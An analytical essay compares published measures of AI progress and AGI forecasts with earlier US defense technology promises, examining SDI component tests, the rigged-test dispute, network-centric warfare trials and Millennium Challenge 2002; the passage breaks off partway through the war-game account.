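# Measurable AI progress compared with unverifiable promises of defense transformation

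## What the comparison claims and what it would take to be true

Since the Second World War the United States has repeatedly looked to new technology for a decisive military advantage, and its officials have often promised more than the technology delivered. Some security analysts see forecasts that artificial general intelligence is near as the same kind of promise. One reply is that AI differs from the older cases because people can follow its progress in published numbers.

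President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 as a program to defend the United States against a large nuclear missile attack. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Herbert Lin, 2026) describes the most ambitious version of the plan as a network of sensors, satellites, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and non-nuclear interceptors that would detect Soviet launches, track the warheads and destroy them in flight. The program's director, Gen. James Abrahamson, said that "we can do just about anything, technically, if we just decide to do it." Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, argued that solutions were certain to turn up because the goal was so desirable. Engineers tested parts of the system, but in 1993 the Pentagon renamed the SDI organization and turned it toward defenses against shorter-range missiles. Lin notes that the United States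 spent tens of billions of dollars on SDI without ever deploying a defensive weapon.

The Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) was an idea with no single program behind it. Soviet military writers of the 1980s thought that American sensors and precision weapons together were undercutting the Soviet advantage in troop numbers. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, broadened the idea to mean any new combination of operations and organization, usually driven by technology, that makes older ways of fighting obsolete. Blitzkrieg was one example. After precision weapons did well against Iraq in 1991, some people in defense began to speak of *the* RMA and to expect technology to remove much of war's confusion. Proponents of one version, network-centric warfare, expected data links between forces to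 multiply their fighting power. US forces partly met these expectations in 2003 when they quickly beat Iraq's regular army, but the insurgency that followed exposed the limits of the same technology.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but definitions vary a good deal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each contributor uses their own definition. According to the editors, most definitions include human-level performance or better on valuable tasks, across a general range, with a degree of autonomy. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, deliberately stretches the term to cover anything computers do that until recently only people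 could. Others set the bar far higher. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little unless one knows which definition the forecaster used.

### The argument from past defense hype

Writers connected with the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, compare AI with earlier military technologies in The New Republic's *A.I. Won’t Transform War. It’ll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer* (2024). Their examples are the nuclear weapons of the 1950s, the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Reagan's missile shield (SDI) and the networked warfare of the 1990s (the RMA). They write that American military history is full of "tales of miracle weapons" that either disappointed or did not suit the wars the country actually fought. They expect the same of AI weapons, and they point to the investors who profit from the promises.

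Lin gives the better account of why such different technologies belong together. His examples include rail guns, hypersonic missiles and lasers, which have little physics in common, but people make claims about them under similar conditions. A program manager who admits to problems may lose the budget to a rival program, so reports tend to be optimistic. Military culture prizes a "can-do" attitude. Planners also fall for what Lin calls the fallacy of the last move, the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage, as if the opponent would not respond. None of these conditions depends on the technology, so there is no obvious reason they would not apply to AI.

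A closer precedent also dates from 1983, the year of Reagan's announcement, when the Pentagon's research arm began a ten-year, $1 billion program in machine intelligence. In *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) recall that computer scientists called the program unrealistic from the start, and that funders abandoned promising work because the Pentagon considered it a failure. Their conclusion differs from the Quincy writers', however. They regard AI as a transformative technology and fear that inflated expectations will again deprive the United States of its benefits.

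People who doubt AGI itself mostly argue on other grounds. Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", but he never mentions SDI or the RMA. Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy, points to the firms and contractors who gain from it, and argues that machines lack the commitments that human judgment depends on. He also sets a very high bar for AGI, which he treats as one system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues from technical obstacles such as unreliable reasoning, scarce training data and fabricated answers. His historical examples are the red scares and the domino theory, which he uses to warn of what governments do when they believe a threat is existential.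 Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months*, compares the promises of superintelligence in Washington with those he knows from fusion energy.

So readers have to assemble for themselves the skeptics' argument that uses SDI and the RMA to draw a conclusion about AGI. It runs roughly like this. Defense institutions have often promised that a technology would transform war, and many of those promises failed. People with similar incentives make promises about AGI in similar language, so outsiders should discount those promises heavily.

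That argument depends on how well its reference class was chosen. Lin looked for cases of excessive optimism, so his list cannot supply a failure rate. He also gives cases that went the other way. Government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system GPS in 1977 because its future users had not formally established a need for it, but nearly every American military vehicle and weapon now relies on it. Lin concludes only that optimism about military technology is unjustified at least some of the time, and that people tend to overrate a technology's effects in the short run and underrate them in the long run. The short-run tendency counts against a forecast of AGI within a few years.

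### The reply in five premises

Much of the reply comes from Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and was raising money for an investment fund with the same thesis, so the skeptics' point about incentives applies to him as well. The full reply, like the full skeptical argument, is a thing of parts:

1. *AI progress comes in published quantities.* Aschenbrenner states yearly growth rates for compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
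2. *Outsiders can check those quantities.* He based his chart of past and future growth on public estimates.
3. *Their trends have predicted later results.* Of the people who foresaw recent progress he writes, in a chapter that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, that "all they did was trust the trendlines", and that the trendlines were right.
4. *SDI and the RMA had nothing comparable.* Fearon comes nearest to this when he observes that military forecasts generally concern events for which no real test data can exist.
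5. *Their failure is therefore weak evidence about AI.* Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called AI different from earlier leaps such as nuclear weapons and space flight, in a speech that Lin quotes. Sullivan's words there concern AI's transformative potential, with no appeal to measurement.

The comparison depends on the fourth and fifth premises, which have the least published support. Fearon's remark is about the limits of AGI itself, since he doubts that even a very advanced system could forecast the outcome of a nuclear first strike. Lin does distinguish AI from lasers and rail guns, but because of its breadth, and he concludes that people should judge it case by case.

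The first premise is easier to examine. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), a seminar abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, gives the rates as about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for compute and another 0.5 for algorithms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Multiplying the two gives what Aschenbrenner calls effective compute, which would grow tenfold each year and ten-thousandfold in four years. These claims are definite enough to turn out false. But the abstract gives no rate for a third ingredient, the "unhobbling" gains that come from turning a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks. The result also has no unit. Aschenbrenner describes it by analogy, comparing the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the step from preschooler to smart high-schooler, and expects another of that size.

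Lindsay disputes the first two premises together. He says the data on AI progress are "highly interpreted and contested", and that extrapolations from them give an "illusion of precision" that suits people with something to sell. If he is right, published numbers make matters worse because they make a guess look authoritative. He names a forecast he distrusts, the scenario "AI 2027", but no specific faulty measurement, so his criticism needs to be checked against each measure separately.

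Kannegieter, though a skeptic, strengthens the second premise. To show that models could not reason, he cited a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare models. In July 2024, the best model scored 43 percent on the abstract puzzles of the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, while people averaged 84 percent. The model's score soon went out of date, but a skeptic with no access to the companies could use a public score to challenge an enthusiast, and anyone could later check whether the gap had closed.

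Even if the first four premises are true, whether the fifth follows depends on why the older promises failed. If they failed because nobody could tell whether the work was making progress, then a technology with good measurements is a different case. But measurement helps much less if they failed because progress on the parts did not add up to success in war. The Navy's rail gun, an electromagnetic cannon, is a difficult case for the reply. Its performance was measured, mainly as speed and range, and early tests went well. Those measurements were real but did not decide the outcome. The Navy cancelled the gun in 2021, after fifteen years and about $500 million, because the barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired too slowly and ships had too little electrical power to spare.

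### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who give the reply can easily shift between the claims that models are improving, that AGI is near, and that AGI will transform military power. Aschenbrenner holds all three. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, combines the last two, arguing that AGI may emerge within a decade and that the free world must win the race to it. Yet many informed people accept one claim and reject another. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, said in a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025 (*Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*) that AI is already vastly transformative but that he is skeptical of the very concept of AGI. He called progress "spiky", meaning quick in some abilities and slow in others.

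Scores and growth rates are direct evidence only about the first claim. The second also requires showing that the tests measure abilities that matter outside the tests, that the trend will continue, and that the gains will spread across most intellectual work. Each of these can fail separately. Kannegieter, for example, cites estimates that high-quality public training data could run out around 2028, which would threaten the trend without casting doubt on any past measurement. Aschenbrenner's central claim is narrower than many definitions of AGI. He thinks it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and adds that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". It also requires believing that growth in effective compute will translate into the ability to do that work. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the RAND collection, makes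 the broader forecast that in 2027 AI will be capable of most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer.

Turning AI progress into military power takes still more steps, and Fearon shows this best because he grants his opponents almost everything. Even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, he argues, people would still have to build factories and settle production processes. A military would then have to make thousands more decisions to turn the drones into a working capability, amid people who disagree and withhold information. Fearon also considers an AGI that perfects the missile shield Reagan wanted, and notes that a nuclear-armed rival could respond by smuggling small weapons into the country ahead of time. He concludes that AGI probably would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, though he worries that it would put weapons of mass destruction within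 reach of small groups. Either change could count as "transforming" defense, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

CSET reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the RMA. Technology has to enter military systems, and then commanders need new ways of operating and often new organizations. Judging AI by those steps, CSET found it unlikely to reshape war in the near term. Many of the military programs it examined were young at the time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that AI's large effects will depend on its gradual spread, and that AGI is a poor milestone for those effects (summarized in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

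AI might, however, change war without reaching AGI. Danzig thinks that AI's growing ability to attack and defend software already gives whoever moves first a large but temporary advantage. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and RAND colleagues, 2026) notes a growing belief among policymakers and analysts that AI will transform war, and recommends that the US military look for uses that exploit mass, deception, delegated command and resilience to cyberattack. Someone who argues this way does not need the second claim, but must provide evidence from the military use in question.

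### Four questions for every case

The dispute becomes more tractable if one puts the same four questions to the old programs and to the new measures:

1. Did anyone publish a quantity meant to show progress?
2. Could outsiders check it?
3. Did its trend predict later results?
4. Did it track performance in use?

The first three questions correspond to the reply's first three premises, and asking them of SDI and network-centric warfare tests the fourth. For the contrast to hold, the answers should be mostly yes for AI and mostly no for the defense programs. The contrast weakens to the extent that the older programs had good numbers or the AI measures have bad ones.

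The military claim depends on how well a system does with real users, in real conditions, against real opponents. This is usually called operational performance, and none of the premises covers it. Lin describes an experimental target-recognition algorithm trained on data showing a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it several missiles seen from nearly overhead, it worked about a quarter of the time and reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Opponents may also try to evade a system. A squad of Marines got past another recognition system, which had learned how people walk and move, by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of themselves, and somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet.

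## The Strategic Defense Initiative: tested parts and an untested whole

The reply's fourth premise, that the older defense programs had nothing comparable to AI's published numbers, is wrong about SDI's components. By 1987 anyone could look up how powerful the experimental lasers were and how powerful they needed to be. But nobody could measure how well the finished system would work against a Soviet attack.

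### Lasers and beams against a stated requirement

Scientists disagreed sharply about Reagan's proposal, so the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, convened a study group to give the public debate some technical grounding. Its members came from universities, industry and government laboratories, including the Air Force's own weapons laboratory. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, compared directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) with what missile defense would demand of them. Every candidate, they estimated, needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it. Some of their figures, with the gaps worked out as multiples, were these:

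| Device | Achieved by 1987 | Needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride), power | over 200 kilowatts | at least 20 megawatts | at least 100 times |
| Excimer laser, energy per pulse | about 10 kilojoules | at least 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser at a wavelength of 1 micrometer, peak power | about 1 megawatt | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts | 100,000 to 1 million times |
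| Electron beam, distance traveled | 95 meters | over 1,000 kilometers | over 10,000 times |
| Mirror that corrects for the atmosphere, number of actuators | fewer than 100 | more than 10,000 | at least 100 times |

Chemical lasers, which draw their energy from a reaction between gases, were closest to the goal and had the longest history, but their long wavelengths required very large mirrors. Physicists found free-electron lasers, which make light by sending electrons through an undulating magnetic field, more attractive, but these had much further to go. A stronger beam would also need mirrors that could survive it and a power supply to match, so all three had to improve together. Just keeping a space platform running between battles would take 100 to 700 kilowatts, which the group thought would require a nuclear reactor on every platform, perhaps a hundred or more in all.

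Bloembergen and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had the information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that getting it would take a decade or more of intensive research even if everything went well.

These figures have the advantage of a target, which the growth rates in Aschenbrenner's essay lack. A 200-kilowatt laser has one-hundredth the power of a 20-megawatt one, but there is no agreed level of effective compute at which AGI begins.

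Supporters of SDI immediately attacked the study. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory published a 70-page reply, and in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued over whether "a decade or more" was too pessimistic. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, conceded in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the report was "basically good physics" as far as it went, but complained that the physicists had treated all lasers alike and overlooked how fast the work was moving. The first charge is weak, because the study gives a separate estimate for each type of laser. The second is more serious, because a hundredfold gap would close in about seven years if performance doubled every year, but would remain if performance had stalled. However, Heritage's example was a single particle accelerator that had done much better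 than expected, which is not enough to establish a rate of progress.

The SDI Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program, took a milder position. In its package of material on the dispute, the head of its directed-energy office welcomed "informed, vigorous debate" on the weapons' usefulness and timetable. Outsiders could therefore check the components, and the program's supporters could check their work.

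The ten-year estimate did not get a clean test. Six years later, *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1993 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the same weapons. It found that the SDIO had spent $873 million on the space-based chemical laser, compared with $1,121 million in its 1984 plan, and thought it needed two more years. The ground-based lasers had received $1,244 million of a planned $1,721 million. The gaps the physicists had identified remained, but their estimate assumed intensive research, and a defender of the program could fairly answer that funding had fallen short.

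George Pake, who headed the committee that reviewed the APS study, noted that during the study the SDIO had shifted its near-term plans to kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Lasers and beams would mostly help to tell warheads from decoys. The best public measurements of SDI therefore covered weapons the program no longer planned to rely on first.

### Two disputed measurements

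The public could examine almost nothing about the X-ray laser, a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion that destroys it as it fires. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested it in underground nuclear explosions and reported encouraging readings of its brightness, which is roughly how much power a beam concentrates in a narrow cone. Other weapons scientists doubted the readings because the detectors might have added to the signal and made the beam look brighter than it was.

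Outsiders could not settle this because the data were secret. The APS group's proposal had excluded lasers pumped by nuclear explosions from evaluation as "an inherently classified subject". A subcommittee eventually reviewed the work, and Bloembergen and colleagues reported that someone had demonstrated such a laser but that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful. Their summary gives the shortfall for the other weapons in powers of ten but gives no figure for this one.

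The Homing Overlay Experiment produced better evidence. Army engineers began it in 1977, six years before Reagan's speech, to test whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead by collision alone. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth hit a mock warhead over the Pacific on June 10, 1984. According to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by the Army's missile defense historians, the two objects closed at more than four miles per second, and radar, optical sensors and a specially equipped aircraft confirmed the target's destruction.

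In August 1993, four former Reagan administration officials told the New York Times that the program had rigged that test, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. They described a campaign to mislead the Soviet Union with false information, which also reached Congress and helped win funding. One charge was that a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor to it. Former officials responded in the Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*. Frank Gaffney said the interceptor carried no receiver for such a signal, and Weinberger said there had been no reason to deceive Moscow, which "knew what we were doing".

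Weinberger was wrong about the deception. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to pass off near misses as hits in the first two tests to influence Soviet opinion of American defenses. According to European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), the plan was to load the target with explosives so that it would blow up even if the interceptor flew past. The interceptors missed by too much for the trick to fool anyone, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before the third test. GAO agreed with the Army about the fourth test, and Gaffney was right about the beacon. The interceptor had steered itself with its infrared sensor, and the collision had destroyed the target.

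But engineers had also made the target easier for that sensor to see. GAO thought this reasonable, given how uncertain the engineers were about the sensor, and found that the Army had not misrepresented the result. But the Pentagon had not told Congress about the brighter target or the deception plan. Senator David Pryor, who had requested the investigation, still believed the enhancement was part of a pattern of deception.

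The hit was real, and it is good evidence that an interceptor could steer itself into a collision in space. It is much weaker evidence that the sensor would have found an ordinary warhead, let alone one that an enemy had tried to hide. Congress needed to know about the enhancement to see this difference, but it did not find out until ten years after the test, more than a year after the defense secretary had declared the Star Wars era over.

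### Why the whole resisted testing

Even if every laser and interceptor had met its specification, computers would still have had to detect an attack, sort warheads from decoys, assign each target to a weapon and check which shots had worked, all within minutes. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, sat on an SDIO panel on this problem until he resigned in June 1985. He did not object to weapons research in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could ever trust the software.

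Parnas's argument begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a system that continuous mathematics describes well, small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the outputs, so an engineer can test it at a limited number of points and rely on the mathematics in between. A large program has a vast number of distinct internal states and doesn't behave this smoothly, so it can pass one test and fail on a case that looks nearly identical. Programmers compensate with long trials in realistic conditions, and then with repairs in the field. Parnas recalled programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

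Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test SDI, and a war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake in the software. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about the targets, such as how they move and what they look like to a sensor, and the enemy could change these characteristics on the day of battle.

Designers also could not count on the system to degrade gracefully as parts failed. Parnas had seen software do that only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. An enemy attacking the defense itself would undermine all of these conditions at once. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." This conclusion is about what anyone could know, so it could be true even if the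 system would in fact have worked.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came to a similar view after a study of almost two years. Its report *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that software trouble would make a deployed system fail catastrophically. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* restated this as a system that "likely would" fail on first use. Supporters of SDI protested that the press had distorted the finding. They were partly right, because a significant probability can still be well under half, though even a probability that low would matter for a shield against nuclear attack.

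Defenders also had a technical answer. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposes splitting the job among many smaller programs that could keep fighting without a central computer. This would make each program simpler and remove a single point of failure. It does little to address Parnas's main difficulty, since a small program would be as untested against the enemy's decoys as a large one. Some computer scientists who thought the software feasible acknowledged that it might require new ways of testing programs. The SDIO evidently saw the problem as well. Its *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* records shortfalls between the testing the system needed and the technology its planners expected to have.

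### Three layers and 10,000 warheads

Planners hoped several imperfect layers would together make a very good defense. Suppose 10,000 warheads face three layers, the first attacking missiles as they climb, the second attacking warheads in space, and the third attacking them as they fall. If each layer independently stops a share *p* of whatever reaches it, the number that get through is 10,000 × (1 − *p*)³.

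If each layer stops 80 percent of the warheads that reach it, 2,000 of 10,000 get through the first layer, 400 the second and 80 the third. At 60 percent, 4,000 get through the first, 1,600 the second and 640 the third. Each layer lets through twice the share it did before, so eight times as many warheads get through all three. To keep the expected number below one, which is closer to what Reagan promised, each layer would have to stop more than 95 percent.

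Finding out whether *p* is 80 or 60 percent takes many test shots, and the Homing Overlay Experiment consisted of only four. Three hits in four shots, for example, would occur about 41 percent of the time if the true rate were 80 percent and about 35 percent of the time if it were 60, so that result would hardly favor either rate. With fifty shots, the expected hits are 40 and 30, and the two rates are usually easy to tell apart.

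More money could have paid for more test shots, but the testers would still have chosen the targets. An 80 percent success rate against American decoys would not have established the success rate against Soviet decoys, which Soviet engineers could design after studying the defense. Even combat does not always establish a missile's success rate, as the later dispute over the Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War showed.

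The formula also assumes that the layers fail independently, which no test of a single layer can check. Using the same kind of arithmetic for cloud cover, the APS physicists calculated that five ground-based lasers would give a 99.7 percent chance of a clear sky over at least one, provided the sites were far enough apart to have unrelated weather. Nothing guarantees that the layers of a missile defense would be similarly independent. If a disguise that fools one layer fools all three, the same fifth of the warheads gets past each of them, and 2,000 arrive instead of 80, even though each layer stops 80 percent when tested alone.

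A weak first layer can also overload the second. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union could launch half a million or more objects, most of them decoys. A first layer that stopped 80 percent of them would leave 100,000 for the second to sort, and one that stopped 60 percent would leave 200,000. If the second layer's computers could track, say, 150,000 objects, the drop from 80 to 60 percent would overload them. The physicists warned that near that limit the defense would degrade "catastrophically rather than linearly".

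A simulation can run all three layers together, but someone has to supply the values of *p*, the decoys and the links between the layers, which are the things in dispute. The auditors were still making this kind of complaint late in the program's life. Environment Hawai`i's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman* quotes them pointing out that the SDIO still had to rely on unproven technologies and learn to combine them into a reliable system.

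### Nitze's standard

The Reagan administration did offer the public a way to judge the whole system. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, its senior adviser on arms control, set three conditions for deploying a defense. The State Department's *Editorial Note* places the speech just before new arms talks with Moscow. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), the defense had to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding to the defense had to cost less than the extra offense needed to overcome the addition. Otherwise the Soviet Union could overcome it by building more missiles at no greater cost.

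This was a serious standard because it accounted for the opponent's response, which people overlook when they commit what Lin calls the fallacy of the last move. A defense could fail it even if every interceptor worked, for example if a decoy balloon cost the attacker less than it cost the defender to identify it.

The program could have failed Nitze's test on paper, before anyone built it, but passing would have required data that did not exist. Pake explained that the APS group had not estimated costs because too little was known about the hardware, and the cost of Soviet countermeasures was even harder to estimate. The limited evidence available looked bad for the program. The physicists called the survival of equipment in space "highly questionable", and they suspected that countermeasures, including attacks on the defense's own satellites, might be easier and cheaper to develop than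 the defensive weapons they would defeat.

### Whether "unverifiable" is fair

"Unverifiable" is too strong a word for the components. Outsiders compared the lasers with a requirement and published the result, and auditors eventually established what had happened in the 1984 intercept test over the Pacific. The Army's historians point out that the hit in that test led to a family of interceptors that the United States later deployed. Secrecy about measurements did real damage, most of all with the X-ray laser, but that is a different problem from having no measurements.

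It is fair to call the shield that Reagan described unverifiable. Nobody could measure how well it would protect a country, because that depended on an attack no one could rehearse and on choices the enemy had not yet made. Governments trust their missiles even though nobody has ever tested a full-scale nuclear attack, but an attacker can lose a large share of its warheads and still destroy the other side's cities, while a shield over those cities has almost no room for error. More modest aims would have been easier to check. The APS physicists noted that defending protected military sites would require much less of the weapons. At those sites, a defense that stops six warheads in ten may be worth having.

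This narrows the fourth premise. SDI had no measure of how the finished system would perform in war, and AI's training statistics do not provide one for military AI either. The program did have measurements of its parts, and in 1987 they were a better guide than General Abrahamson's assurances.

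## Network-centric warfare: what the Pentagon measured and what it assumed

SDI at least had a definite task, stopping missiles, whereas most statements of the RMA are too general to test. Network-centric warfare comes closest to a testable theory because it names a cause (data networks) and an effect (more fighting power). The Pentagon also ran large trials of it.

### What the proponents predicted

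Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer on Andrew Marshall's staff, wrote the best-known American statement of the RMA in July 1992. A think tank he later directed published it as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). His definition was close to Marshall's, but he also roughly estimated that capabilities might grow by an order of magnitude or more over those of similar forces in the previous ten to twenty years.

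Krepinevich's tenfold gain is hard to test because he did not say in which mission it would appear and allowed several decades for the change. He also expected the revolution to alter how people define and measure military effectiveness. If the measure changes along with the forces, nobody can say whether the gain was tenfold. Krepinevich called his suggestions very tentative, and Marshall's foreword describes the work as speculation about the future. *Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave the hypothesized revolution twenty to fifty years, so the prediction could not be judged wrong before 2045.

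In *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), Adm. William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1990s, argued that a "system of systems" joining sensors, commanders and weapons would let American forces see a battlefield 200 miles on a side, day or night, in any weather.

Vice Adm. Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka named network-centric warfare and set out its theory in a January 1998 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute. They expected networks to produce "speed of command", where commanders act before an enemy can respond, and "self-synchronization", where units coordinate without waiting for orders. Together these would lead to "lockout", leaving the enemy with no useful options. Proponents took that idea from business, where VHS videotape had shut out the competing Betamax format. They also invoked Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from computing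 that a network's power grows with the square of the number of its members. Taken literally, it means that a network of eight aircraft is four times as powerful as a network of four.

In his rebuttal, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Marine colonel T. X. Hammes objected to the article's use of business studies as evidence about war. He read the article as promising total dominance over enemies who would have no choice but to submit. His reading is an opponent's, but it fits the idea of lockout.

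Events could have counted against some of these claims but not others:

| Claim | Result that would have counted against it |
|---|---|
| Capabilities may grow tenfold or more (Krepinevich) | None, without a stated mission and date |
| Forces will see a battlefield 200 miles on a side (Owens) | Sensors that miss many targets in an area of that size |
| Networked forces fight better (Cebrowski and Garstka) | No difference between matched units with and without a network |
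| Speed locks out the enemy's options (Cebrowski and Garstka) | A poorly networked enemy that keeps finding effective responses |

Even the testable claims rested on vague terms. Cebrowski had introduced speed of command and self-synchronization in a 1997 briefing without defining either. Four years later, Smith (2001) was still asking in *Network-centric Warfare* what the concept was. Smith proposed judging it by its effect on would-be enemies in peace and war, which is sensible but very hard to measure.

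### Twelve thousand training sorties

The best measurement began before the theory had many supporters. In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that any of them has detected. Pilots flew more than 12,000 sorties of mock combat during regular training. Two to eight "Blue" fighters, directed by a radar plane, fought "Red" groups of up to sixteen. Red's capability stayed the same, and its pilots had only voice radio.

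These were the average numbers of Red aircraft "shot down" for each Blue aircraft lost:

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

For every 100 Red aircraft that Blue shot down by day, it lost about 32 of its own without the link and 12 with it. The effect is large and nearly the same by day and by night.

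Link 16 probably helped because it gave pilots aircraft positions faster than voice radio could, and in a form they could see. Over a voice channel, a controller can pass on about three positions every ten seconds, and each pilot has to turn the words into a mental picture while listening for the next report. A ten-second-old position is of little use against a fast jet. Link 16 divides each second into 128 time slots, any of which can carry one precise position, and shows the positions on a cockpit screen. Pilots who had flown with it said they spent much less time working out where everyone was. Wingmen could attack instead of standing guard, and one fighter could chase an enemy toward others that were waiting with their radars off.

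The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, under Cebrowski, then asked RAND to find out whether the theory explained the gain. In RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues (2005) tested a chain of four steps, in which a network improves information sharing, sharing improves the pilots' common picture of the fight, a better picture lets them coordinate faster, and faster coordination makes them much more effective. They scored each force from 0 to 1 at successive stages. With Link 16, information quality rose from 0.40 to 0.91, awareness from 0.45 to 0.91, and decision-making from 0.20 to 1.00.

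Only the final score, for effectiveness, came from the flights. The researchers calculated information quality from the capacities of the radios in one hypothetical four-against-four aircraft fight. They reused the information scores for awareness, but assumed that a pilot had a 50 percent chance of still being able to use an older position. They had no data on the decisions pilots made, so they scored decision-making by whether the pilots would have known enough to carry out four improved tactics. They learned of those tactics from formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four more. Garstka, who had helped invent the theory, monitored the project, and the researchers thanked him for "significant personal contributions."

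RAND concluded that the network-centric hypothesis had been "validated" for this mission, but also wrote that a lack of data left the analysis "not fully conclusive". The second description is more accurate. The flights are good evidence that Link 16 helped, and the interviews make the explanation plausible, but the intermediate scores add little because the researchers had to assume so much to calculate them.

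A comparison of two conditions also gives no trend to extrapolate. The Air Force flew groups of different sizes, so it could have checked whether the benefit grew as Metcalfe's law predicts, but RAND reported only the averages for day and night.

A 2.6-fold gain is well short of tenfold, and it came in a task that suits a network unusually well. A fight between a few aircraft in open sky involves few objects, and each is either friend or enemy. RAND chose air combat partly for this simplicity, and recommended trying the method on stability operations, which are less clear-cut. The United States also had greater needs elsewhere. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground in 2003, and the insurgents who followed had no aircraft, so a better kill ratio between fighters could not help against them. The trials also held Red's equipment constant, whereas a stronger opponent might jam the link or install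 its own.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command, the headquarters in charge of military experiments, tested the larger claims in July and August 2002. Its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an exercise with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations that mixed live forces with computer simulation. The exercise cost $250 million. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), it was meant to test new concepts of network-centric warfare. These included "rapid decisive operations" and "operational net assessment", a database meant to show commanders where an enemy was vulnerable.

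Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red side, a Persian Gulf state resembling Iran. He expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. When the American ultimatum persuaded him that an attack was coming, he struck first with missiles, aircraft and small boats. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) puts the American losses at sixteen warships in about ten minutes, while other accounts put them at nineteen.

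The controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship. In a secret report that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backward from the minimum Blue needed to continue. The simulation had a fault that kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by such missiles, the fleet's losses fell by one ship.

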